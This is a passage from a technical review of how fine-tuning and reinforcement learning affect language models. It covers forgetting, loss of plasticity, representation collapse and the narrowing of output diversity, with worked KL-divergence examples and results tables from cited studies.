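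A constant shift removes no distinctions, so the trace is not itself representational collapse, but it can still interfere with later layers. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of each activation along the trace with the original model's value. Loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models they tested. On ordinary web text, loss fell in two of the models, which means the shift had been making their predictions worse. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, loss rose slightly, by about as much as it did after replacing activations along unrelated directions.

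They interpret the trace as overfitting. If every document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing "baking" whatever the input. To test this, they mixed different amounts of ordinary web text into 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the trace substantially. With equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic.

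This is fairly direct evidence for an effect of narrow data, since the added text was unrelated to the task and the original documents stayed the same. In Llama 3.2 1B, however, the smallest amount of web text removed the trace but also made the model learn the false facts less well. This loss of learning was much smaller in the other two models. Broad fine-tuning for chat left little or no trace, which fits the explanation, although chat data differ from the narrow datasets in more than breadth.

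### Forgetting after imitation and after reinforcement learning

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. Researchers usually measure it by testing the network's outputs, which can get worse while the underlying features survive. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which a little retraining, or a carefully chosen prompt, brought back abilities that had seemed lost.

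Their own experiments compare supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. They trained models on one of three tasks: following precise instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They measured the average drop in accuracy across the other tasks, a mathematics test and two safety tests. The SFT models were trained to imitate correct answers from a larger Llama model. The reinforcement-learning models were trained with GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt.

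| Model and training task | SFT: gain on task | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
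| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

All figures are percentage points, and a negative loss means a small improvement. The reinforcement-learning models forgot far less, although the training tasks were equally narrow. Narrow data alone therefore does not determine how much a model forgets.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers the model generates during training. GRPO normally includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing it had little effect except when Llama models trained on instructions. A simpler algorithm without GRPO's relative scoring learned less but also forgot little. SFT could also avoid most of the forgetting if the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data and trained on the correct ones. Generating answers only once, before training began, was not enough.

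*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that on the many tasks with several correct answers, reinforcement learning tends towards the solution closest to the original model. Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and spreads the remaining 0.5 over wrong ones. The closest distribution with only correct answers doubles their probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, and its KL divergence from the original is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training on demonstrations that always use the less likely correct answer would move the model to a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.30, without making it more accurate than the closest distribution.

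To test the idea, the researchers pretrained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the networks forgot about clothing. When the researchers chose labels for supervised fine-tuning that stayed as close as possible to the original network's answers, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

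This bears on the rigid-objective hypothesis. A reward that accepts any correct answer lets a model keep its existing preferences among them, while a fixed demonstration gives credit to one particular answer. In this experiment, the narrower target did more damage. (How varied the model's answers remain on the new task is a separate matter.)

Divergence predicts forgetting less reliably in larger models. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model experiments, but Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, SFT on the model's own answers to knowledge questions produced a divergence of 3.0 and lowered scores on other tasks by 14.0 points, while GRPO on Countdown produced a divergence of 34.9 and lowered them by 0.9. Divergence may still be useful for comparing runs on one task,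 but it is not a general measure of forgetting.

### What happens inside the models that forget

Shenfeld and colleagues also compared representations before and after fine-tuning, using random paragraphs from Wikipedia and models that had reached similar accuracy on the new task. The reinforcement-learning model had a similarity of 0.94 to the original and the SFT model had 0.56, measured by a version of centred kernel alignment based only on each text's nearest neighbours. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a similar contrast for individual attention heads in a three-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions. The model learned the task faster with SFT, but SFT disrupted more of its existing circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular computation.

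Larger internal changes accompany more forgetting in these comparisons. In the digit experiment, however, the distance activations moved explained only about half of the variation in forgetting, and the relation differed between training methods. Alignment scores don't show whether features were lost or gained, so new probes for the forgotten abilities would better test whether the features had disappeared.

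The contrast between the two methods also has exceptions. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that SFT reinforces only the strategies in its demonstrations, while reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems. How much a model forgets during SFT then depends on how well the demonstrations suit it. When trained on demonstrations from a large Qwen model, a smaller Qwen model forgot less broadly than a Gemma model, and on one difficult science test it outperformed the models trained with reinforcement learning. The smaller Qwen model was a base model and the Gemma model had already been post-trained, so belonging to the same model family as the source of the demonstrations may not be the only reason.

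Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, this began when the new task was far from anything the model already did. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that models forgot even on the prompts used for training. In mathematics, they kept learning to solve new problems but increasingly lost the ability to solve others, so pass@1 improved little and pass@32 fell. In coding, they forgot little, but replaying earlier training material still raised both measures in all three models. Average accuracy can therefore hide forgetting within a single task.

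### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn something new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues report in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) that standard networks trained on a long series of tasks eventually learn no better than a shallow network. For the main experiment, described in their preprint *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), they built 2,000 tasks from ImageNet, each requiring a network to tell two classes apart after training on 1,200 images. They tested the network only on the current task, so forgetting earlier ones could not lower its score.

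Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the level of a linear classifier. At lower learning rates, it rose over the first few tasks before declining. The sequence covered ImageNet's thousand classes, so the cause cannot be a lack of variety in the data as a whole, but each stage was narrow and the task kept changing.

Inactive units are one possible reason for the loss of plasticity. A ReLU, a common type of unit, outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. If the input is negative for every example, the unit's output and gradient are always zero, so gradient descent can't reactivate it by changing the unit's own weights. Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation, which gives new random weights to a small fraction of the least useful units after each example. In their experiments, it maintained plasticity throughout training. A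 penalty on large weights also helped considerably, while the Adam optimiser and dropout, both widely used, made the problem worse.

In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) measured what happens to representations as training data change. They studied agents that learn to play Atari games or control simulated robots with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. An agent's data change constantly because it reaches new situations as it improves. The researchers defined feature rank as the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the variance in the last hidden layer.

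The rank of the policy network, which chooses the actions, declined in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight robot experiments. Training for more passes on each batch of experience made the rank fall faster. Copies of the network saved later in training were also worse at learning arbitrary new targets, and this ability dropped sharply around the time the rank collapsed.

In the worst cases, nearly all the units in the last hidden layer were inactive, and the network gave the available actions the same, nearly uniform probabilities in every state of the game. Its representations had collapsed completely, but its actions still varied, like the captions of the hypothetical writer that ignores its photograph.

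### Is falling rank a cause or a symptom?

At that extreme, the collapse is enough to explain the failure, and the policy can do little to recover because its units are inactive. It is harder to tell whether a moderate fall in rank explains a failure.

The evidence on timing is mixed. Rank declined in five Atari games, but performance collapsed in only three. Performance might have collapsed in the other two with longer training, since agents that made fewer passes over each batch also collapsed eventually. In the critic, a second network that predicts future rewards, rank often fell only after the policy had begun to fail and rewards had become scarce, which suggests that the critic's loss of rank was a symptom of the failure. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare from the start, the critic's rank collapsed before the policy's did.

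Low rank could plausibly cause further damage, too. PPO limits each update by ignoring further gains once an action's probability has changed by more than a set proportion. This limit applies to the situations in the current batch. But if two situations have nearly the same vector, an update for one also changes the action probabilities for the other, even after the limit has removed the second one's own gradient. Moalla and colleagues find that the limit becomes unreliable as representations collapse, and that its failure makes the collapse worse.

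The best evidence for a causal role comes from interventions. Adding a penalty on changes in the last hidden layer's values before the ReLU step reduced the collapse in performance. But those values had been growing steadily throughout training, which could both deactivate units and destabilise the policy, and the penalty affects all of these at once. The result supports the view that unhealthy representations contribute to the failure, but it doesn't show that rank is what matters.

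### Several rounds of post-training

Language models now go through several stages of post-training, so they could lose plasticity in a similar way. In *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that successive stages concentrate a model's representations in fewer directions and that this makes the next task harder to learn. If a later task depends on a direction in which the representations barely vary, the model would have to change more to use it.

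The paper includes tables of results, but parts of it read like a study plan, with columns headed "Evidence needed" and "Expected interpretation". Its figures are therefore not a sound basis for any claim about real models. The proposed design is more useful. Researchers would measure every version of a model on the same fixed texts, so that they could not mistake changes in the inputs for changes in the model. They would then teach each version the same new task with the same amount of training.

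Even a strong correlation between effective rank and later learning would not show that a fall in rank slows learning, because each additional training stage also changes the weights, the outputs and the total amount of training. A stricter test would train two versions of the same model to equal scores on the current task, adding a term to the loss for one of them to keep its effective rank high. If both then learned the new task equally fast, the fall in rank would probably be a symptom rather than a cause of slower learning.

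## Why do reward and preference objectives make generated outputs alike?

In a generative adversarial network, the generator's score depends only on the images it produces. If it produces convincing foxes but no badgers, the score doesn't directly penalize the missing badgers. The discriminator, the network that tells generated images from real ones, can learn that foxes are too common among the generated images and start to score them lower. The generator then does better by switching to badgers, the discriminator adjusts again, and this cycle may continue without the generator ever producing a mixture of the two animals. One remedy is to let the discriminator compare the images in a batch so that it can detect a lack of variety.

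Training on a fixed dataset makes a model less likely to drop some kinds of output, because the loss includes every example. A model that gives badgers almost no probability has a large loss on each badger in the data. Reward training for language models is more like adversarial training. The model writes answers, a reward model or a program scores them, and answers the model never writes don't affect the score.

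### Mode-covering and mode-seeking objectives

The KL divergence between a target distribution p and a model's distribution q has two versions:

forward KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

reverse KL = Σ q ln(q/p)

Suppose the target pictures are half foxes and half badgers, but the model draws foxes 99% of the time. The forward KL is about 1.61 and the reverse KL about 0.64. If the model stops drawing badgers, the forward KL becomes infinite, but the reverse KL rises only to ln 2 (about 0.69), because reverse KL weights each kind of picture by how often the model draws it. Researchers therefore call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, uses this difference to explain why ordinary reward maximisation cannot guarantee variety.

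*Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) shows that SFT minimises the forward KL from the demonstrations to the model. Minimising the forward KL from the distribution of all good answers would require samples from that distribution, which *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes are not available in practice. Reinforcement learning samples from the model instead, which leads to the reverse KL. The reverse KL can be an advantage on other tasks. Lambert explains that a mode-seeking update can move probability towards one good answer without disturbing the model's other knowledge, which fits the finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT.

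But the two labels can mislead because, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, they describe models too simple to match the target. A model that can produce only one bell-shaped cluster has to choose between covering two modes badly and covering one well. A flexible model can match the whole target, and both versions of the KL are zero when it does. Large language models are flexible, so the target distribution set by the reward matters more than the choice of KL.

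### How alike are language models' answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of more than 70 language models to each of 100 open-ended requests, which were based on what people had asked chatbots. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. The averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

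Jiang and colleagues compared these figures with the similarity of random pairs of responses, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but those pairs mostly answered different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead used pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs from the original study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with random pairs suggested. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the random pairs only as a reference for the scale.

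Counting ideas gives clearer evidence of concentration than embedding similarity does. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 metaphors for time from 43 of the original models and found that 90.2% compared time to a river. Only 3.3% belonged to the original paper's second cluster, about weaving. Rivers are an old and common human metaphor for time, and neither study has a human baseline, so the models might be reproducing a human preference or exaggerating it.

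Neither study identifies the cause. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data or contamination with other models' output as possible causes, but many of the models they tested had also gone through preference training. To attribute the similarity to a particular training stage, researchers need intermediate versions of one model, such as those of Olmo 3.

### The optimum of a reward with a KL penalty

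Developers usually combine the reward with a penalty that keeps the new model π close to a reference model π_ref, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. The objective to maximise is

J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward of an answer, E_π is the average over the model's answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best possible π, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

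where y is an answer and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln π*(y) − β ln π_ref(y) + β ln Z. Substituting this into J cancels the π_ref terms and leaves an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also uses:

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. Training therefore amounts to minimising the reverse KL divergence between π and π*. DPO's derivation starts from the same optimum, so much of the analysis applies to DPO too.

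For two answers a and b, Z cancels:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Suppose a captioning model gives two captions equal probability, and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9. With β = 0.1, the optimal probabilities have a ratio of e¹, or 73% to 27%. With β = 0.02, the ratio is e⁵, or 99.3% to 0.7%. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value, which makes the higher-reward caption about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A reward model can easily misjudge a caption by 0.1, so the captioning model may produce one caption almost exclusively because of a scoring error.

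*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this optimum gives some probability to every answer the reference model allows, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues study the same formula and conclude that the objective often produces mode collapse by design. The two papers' mathematics is consistent, but they define mode collapse differently. Under the first paper's definition, an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ still counts as preserved, although no user will ever see it.

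### Equal rewards and rare answers

In RLVR, every correct answer usually earns the same reward. The exponential factor is then 1, so the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference model gives one correct method a probability of 30%, another 2%, and wrong answers 68%. As β approaches zero, the optimal probability of wrong answers falls to zero, and those of the two correct methods rise to 93.75% and 6.25%. The rare method becomes more likely but remains 15 times less likely than the other. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the same is true of a forward KL penalty, so switching to that penalty does not change the ratio.

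The optimum keeps all the variety that the reference model had among its correct answers, so it does not show mode collapse relative to that model. It counts as collapse only by the stricter standard that all good answers should be likely.

GX-Chen and colleagues meet that standard by changing the reward. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), picks as an anchor z the good answer that the reference model finds most likely. Every answer y whose reward passes a threshold then gets

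r̄(y) = r(z) + β [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)]

Putting this into the formula for π* cancels π_ref(y), so all answers above the threshold become equally likely. The required change in reward can be small. In the example with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.02, and with β = 0.02, the bonus for the rare method is only 0.02 × ln 15, or about 0.054. However, the cancellation also makes a strange answer that wrongly earns a high reward as likely as a good one.

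One test of MARA trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer 1 or 2 at random, with equal reward for either number. With the ordinary reward, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often. The gains were smaller on open-ended requests. The average number of distinct kinds of response was 4.01 before training, 3.88 and 3.96 after training with two standard algorithms, and 4.14 and 4.62 after training with two versions of MARA, with standard errors of about 0.25. Diversity measured with embeddings fell under every method, including MARA.

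### How common answers pull ahead

The ordinary runs turn out worse than the formula for π* predicts. If training kept the original ratio, a model that preferred 1 should still sometimes write 2, unless its preference was already overwhelming. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) offers an explanation based on how the model changes during training.

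They consider a model that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes. It has one adjustable score zᵢ for each, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ. If training follows the gradient of the average reward, r̄, with very small steps, each score changes at the rate

dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

The factor pᵢ appears because the model learns from an outcome only when it samples that outcome. Two correct answers with the same reward can therefore get updates of different sizes, and the more common answer becomes even more likely relative to the other.

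In the example where the common method has a probability of 0.30, the rare one 0.02 and wrong answers 0.68, the common method's score initially rises 15 times as fast as the rare one's. If we treat the wrong answers as one outcome, we can solve the equations exactly. By the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%, the common method has risen to 98.5% and the rare one has fallen to 0.5%, although it earned full reward every time. The KL-penalised optimum would have given the rare method about 6%.

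A rigid objective's lack of credit for a second method would not, by itself, change the ratio between the two methods. The second method declines because the size of its updates depends on how often the model uses it.

Sinha and colleagues overstate their case when they call the collapse inevitable whatever the exploration strategy, regularisation or optimisation algorithm. The pressure stops if every outcome earns the same reward, because rᵢ then equals r̄. An update rule without the factor pᵢ would keep equally rewarded answers in their starting ratio. A KL penalty changes the objective so that its optimum is π*. The argument is sounder for training without a penalty, where *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) had already proved that two common algorithms, REINFORCE and GRPO, eventually converge to a single answer. A weak penalty may also correct the imbalance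 too slowly to matter in a run of ordinary length, which would explain the experiment with 1 and 2.

Their correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. The scores then change at the rate

dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − pᵢ Σ rₖ

and come to rest when each probability is proportional to its reward. Two captions with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 would end at 52.6% and 47.4%, instead of the 99.3% and 0.7% that a KL penalty with β = 0.02 produces. Proportionality suits rewards that are zero for every bad answer. With graded rewards it could be harmful, because a thousand poor captions with a reward of 0.1 each would together receive about 98% of the probability.

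Sinha and colleagues estimate an outcome's probability from how often it appears in a group of samples for the same prompt. They compared their method with ordinary GRPO on puzzles with a known set of valid answers, and measured the share of those answers that the trained model produced. Their method raised this share from 16.0% to 43.9% for causal graphs, from 31.6% to 90.0% for three-dimensional structures, and from 9.5% to 60.7% for logical rules about genes. With groups of only four samples, the estimate was too coarse, and the share for causal graphs was 17.6%, hardly better than with GRPO.

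The method also has to recognise when two answers are the same. If every poem in a group is worded differently, each has the same estimated frequency, so the correction multiplies all the rewards by the same number. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) extends the approach to continuous outcomes, where exact repeats do not occur.

### When raters prefer familiar text

Human preferences can sharpen the distribution further. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters tend to favour familiar text, which they call typicality bias. Suppose the reward is an answer's true quality s plus a bonus for how likely the reference model finds it:

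r(y) = s(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

where α is the strength of the bias. The optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(s(y)/β)

Training therefore raises the reference probabilities of equally good answers to a power above 1. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the power is 5, and two jokes with probabilities of 60% and 40% end at 88% and 12%. A joke that was ten times less likely than another becomes 100,000 times less likely. Without the bias, the ratios would not have changed.

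Zhang and colleagues found that raters in preference datasets tended to choose the response to which a base model assigned higher probability, even when the two responses were equally correct. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) observes that more data would not remove this bias, because a perfectly accurate reward model would reproduce it. Zhang and colleagues' comparison controls for correctness but not necessarily for clarity or fluency. If clear writing is also more likely under a base model, some of the raters' apparent preference for familiar text could come from a preference for good writing.

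Their remedy changes the prompt and needs no training. Instead of requesting one joke, the user writes something like "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". They reason that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a particular joke, while the most typical reply to this request is a varied list. In creative writing, the method made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did, and more capable models tended to gain more. So the trained models could still produce at least some of the missing variety.

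Much of the benefit of prompting for several answers with their probabilities may come from putting the answers in one reply, where the model can avoid repeating itself, rather than from requesting probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this prompt with a plain request for many answers, using questions with a known set of valid ones. After 100 answers, GPT-4o had covered 92.8% of the valid set with the plain request and 87.2% with the request for probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92.4% with the plain request and 93.8% with probabilities. Putting several answers in one reply would help whatever had caused the collapse, so the prompt's success is not evidence for typicality bias.

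Rewording a request for a single answer has a more limited effect. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The share of classifiable responses using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

### Does RLVR narrow what a model can solve?

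On tasks with checkable answers, a loss of variety can show up as a fall in pass@k, the share of problems a model solves within k attempts. *All Roads Lead to Rome* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared four vision-language models trained with reinforcement learning against the Qwen models they came from. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals solved more problems when allowed several. On a geometry problem, for example, a trained model kept setting up equations and making mistakes, while its original also tried a simpler method that worked. When Tian and colleagues ran GRPO themselves, the diversity of the model's reasoning dropped sharply in the first 20 steps, before the model had seen much of the data.

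Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that such results show a limit to what RLVR can do. If the base model solves more problems in 256 attempts than the trained model does, training seems to have made existing solutions more reliable without adding any. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply that the number of problems solved could fall despite real gains.

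They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 7,500 mathematics problems and recorded which test problems it could solve in 256 attempts. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had not, with most of these gains coming early in training, but it failed on a larger number that the base model had solved. It is unclear whether the gains were new abilities, because a model with a 0.002 probability of solving a problem on each attempt has a 60% chance of failing all 256. Training may have made very rare successes more common, which would be consistent with Yue and colleagues' view.

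Chen and colleagues also varied which problems the model trained on, which gives stronger evidence about the cause of the losses. When they updated the model only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. When they updated it only on problems with higher success rates, pass@256 tended to fall, and the declines were larger at higher success rates. Training with a correctness reward therefore does not always lower pass@256.

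### Training on problems already solved

Chen and colleagues explain the losses with the formula for pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is a problem's success probability. A small increase in p raises it by

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

per unit of p. At k = 256, raising p from 0.001 to 0.002 lifts pass@256 from 0.23 to 0.40. If p is already 1/8, pass@256 differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁵, and no further training on that problem can improve it noticeably. Yet RLVR keeps reinforcing the answers that the model already prefers. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining, and find that most updates fall on problems with at least one correct answer among the eight samples, even in the first pass through the data.

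Later passes made this worse. The share of problems with seven or eight correct samples rose from 16.0% to 64.3% over 20 passes. On two difficult tests, average pass@1 rose from 37.3% after the fifth pass to 37.7% after the twentieth, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after the fifth pass would have kept nearly all of the gain in pass@1.

When one sample in eight is correct, p may be well below 1/8, because a model sometimes solves a much harder problem by luck. Their remedy, Bayesian boundary gating, accounts for this by first treating every value of p as equally likely, then updating on the number of correct samples and computing the expected benefit of further training on the problem. For k = 256, the benefit is 8.73 with no correct samples, 0.27 with one and below 0.01 with two or more. The method weights each problem by its benefit and skips those with almost none. The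 experiments used k = 16, which keeps more problems in training, and also reduced the weight of positive rewards.

The table compares the method with the base model and with the best pass@1 among three other training methods. The average covers nine values of k from 1 to 256, and all figures are percentages.

| Test | pass@1: base | pass@1: best other method | pass@1: gating | pass@256: base → gating | Average: base → gating |
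|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 → 96.6 | 86.8 → 89.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 39.6 | 37.1 | 78.5 → 78.5 | 58.0 → 61.3 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 → 81.1 | 57.6 → 62.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 10.8 | 9.9 | 53.3 → 63.3 | 27.5 → 34.3 |

Gating had the best average on every test, but its pass@1 was 0.9 to 2.5 points below the best alternative's. On three of the tests, its pass@256 matched or barely exceeded the base model's, so the method mostly prevented losses. The ten-point gain on AIME amounts to only three of the test's 30 problems. Chen and colleagues used one training set and models of about seven billion parameters, so the results may differ for larger models or more varied training.

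Other remedies change the penalty. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, attribute part of the fall in pass@k to the usual reverse KL penalty and propose other divergences. But *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL when training a small Qwen model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the model's choices too random.

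More generally, randomness is a poor substitute for useful variety. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), several methods considerably raised the entropy of a model's choices without a matching improvement in reasoning. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) describes image generators whose entropy cannot fall because they add random noise of a fixed size at each step. Reward training still made their finished pictures look increasingly alike.

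## How much of the loss of output diversity comes from the post-training data?

Rewards and preference pairs can narrow a model's answers to a few kinds, but most developers first fine-tune the model on example responses, which may already lack variety. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the data from that of the training method. They measured how much output diversity each stage of post-training removed from the Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a version from every stage.

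### Three routes from one base model

The study covers 13 models with seven billion parameters each: a base model and 12 descendants, which took one of three routes.

- **Think** went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples that reason step by step before answering. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote them. DPO and RLVR followed.
- **Instruct** went through SFT on about 2.2 million direct answers from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, and then DPO and RLVR.
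- **RL-Zero** is a group of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a mixture.

The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from summaries and stories to mathematics, programming and contested topics. They deleted Think's written reasoning and measured the diversity of the final answers as the average cosine distance between their embeddings. The table gives each change as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

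| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | n/a | n/a | −7 | 93 |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep early loss of diversity to its two teachers, whose answers cover a small part of what the base model could write. Little diversity was then left for DPO to remove. Instruct still had some after SFT, and DPO removed much of it.

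Su and colleagues' comparison of 21 measures showed that average pairwise distance is a weak measure of diversity. The Vendi score also fell, from about 3.4 effective answers out of 16 to about 1.8, but it uses the same embeddings, so it isn't independent confirmation. The loss was in meaning more than wording. On story prompts, Think's average distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A language model acting as judge still preferred Think's stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons.

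On one set of contested topics, the average distance between Think's answers fell by 78%. Based on scores from a separate contradiction-detection model, Think's answers still contradicted each other slightly more than they agreed, whereas Instruct's agreed slightly more. Neither measure shows which viewpoints disappeared.

### Wrong answers and lost alternatives

A diversity score also falls when a model stops making varied mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers only, on tests with checkable answers. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model on four of these tests. The last column is the fall in diversity among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers.

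| Test | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

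Nearly all of the apparent collapse on HumanEval comes from losing programs that didn't work, whereas on IFEval it is almost entirely a real narrowing among good answers. Karouzos and colleagues give broadly similar shares in their own summary, except for MBPP, where they put the real narrowing at only 38%.

These shares are also approximate because the measure needs at least two correct answers to a problem, so a weak model is scored on fewer and probably easier problems than a strong one. If easy problems have fewer good solutions, the base model's correct answers vary more than the table suggests, and post-training removed more variety.

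Lost diversity matters in practice when a developer samples several answers and keeps the most common one. On GSM8K, voting among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%. It raised Think's by only 0.4 points, but Think was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve. Two models that each scored about 49% on an algebra test allow a fairer comparison. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and 7 points for Think with its reasoning switched off. Think's correct answers on this test were about half as varied as the RL-Zero model's.

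### Switching off the reasoning

To test whether Think's answers are alike because its reasoning leads to the same answer each time, the researchers inserted an empty block of reasoning at the start of each reply, which made the model answer immediately. Accuracy dropped by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval, but diversity hardly changed on most tasks (on GSM8K, it was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without). The researchers conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights and that removing the reasoning does not undo it.

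The researchers' own figures for summaries don't fit that conclusion. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, switching off the reasoning doubled Think's diversity from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Diversity also rose on two sets of news articles, from 0.091 to 0.220 and from 0.092 to 0.167. But quality fell, as the judge preferred Think's TL;DR summaries to the reference summaries in only 12.5% of cases, down from 38.2%. Much of the recovered diversity may therefore come from bad summaries, but the researchers did not measure the diversity of the good ones separately.

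They also conclude that changes at inference time alone cannot fix the collapse. This is too strong, because asking a trained model for several answers in one reply recovers some variety.

### Do the lineages isolate the data?

Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT model rather than the base model, so Instruct's 38% loss of diversity is the net result of two rounds of SFT. The first round removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and the second restored part of it. This is reasonable evidence that broader data can reverse some of the loss, but it doesn't establish how much diversity the base model would have lost if it had been trained on Instruct's data alone.

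The two SFT datasets differ in content as well as number of sources, since one contains written reasoning and the other direct answers. The preference data also differ, because Instruct's DPO stage added multi-turn conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged. Instruct's larger loss could therefore come from those pairs rather than from the diversity it still had before DPO.

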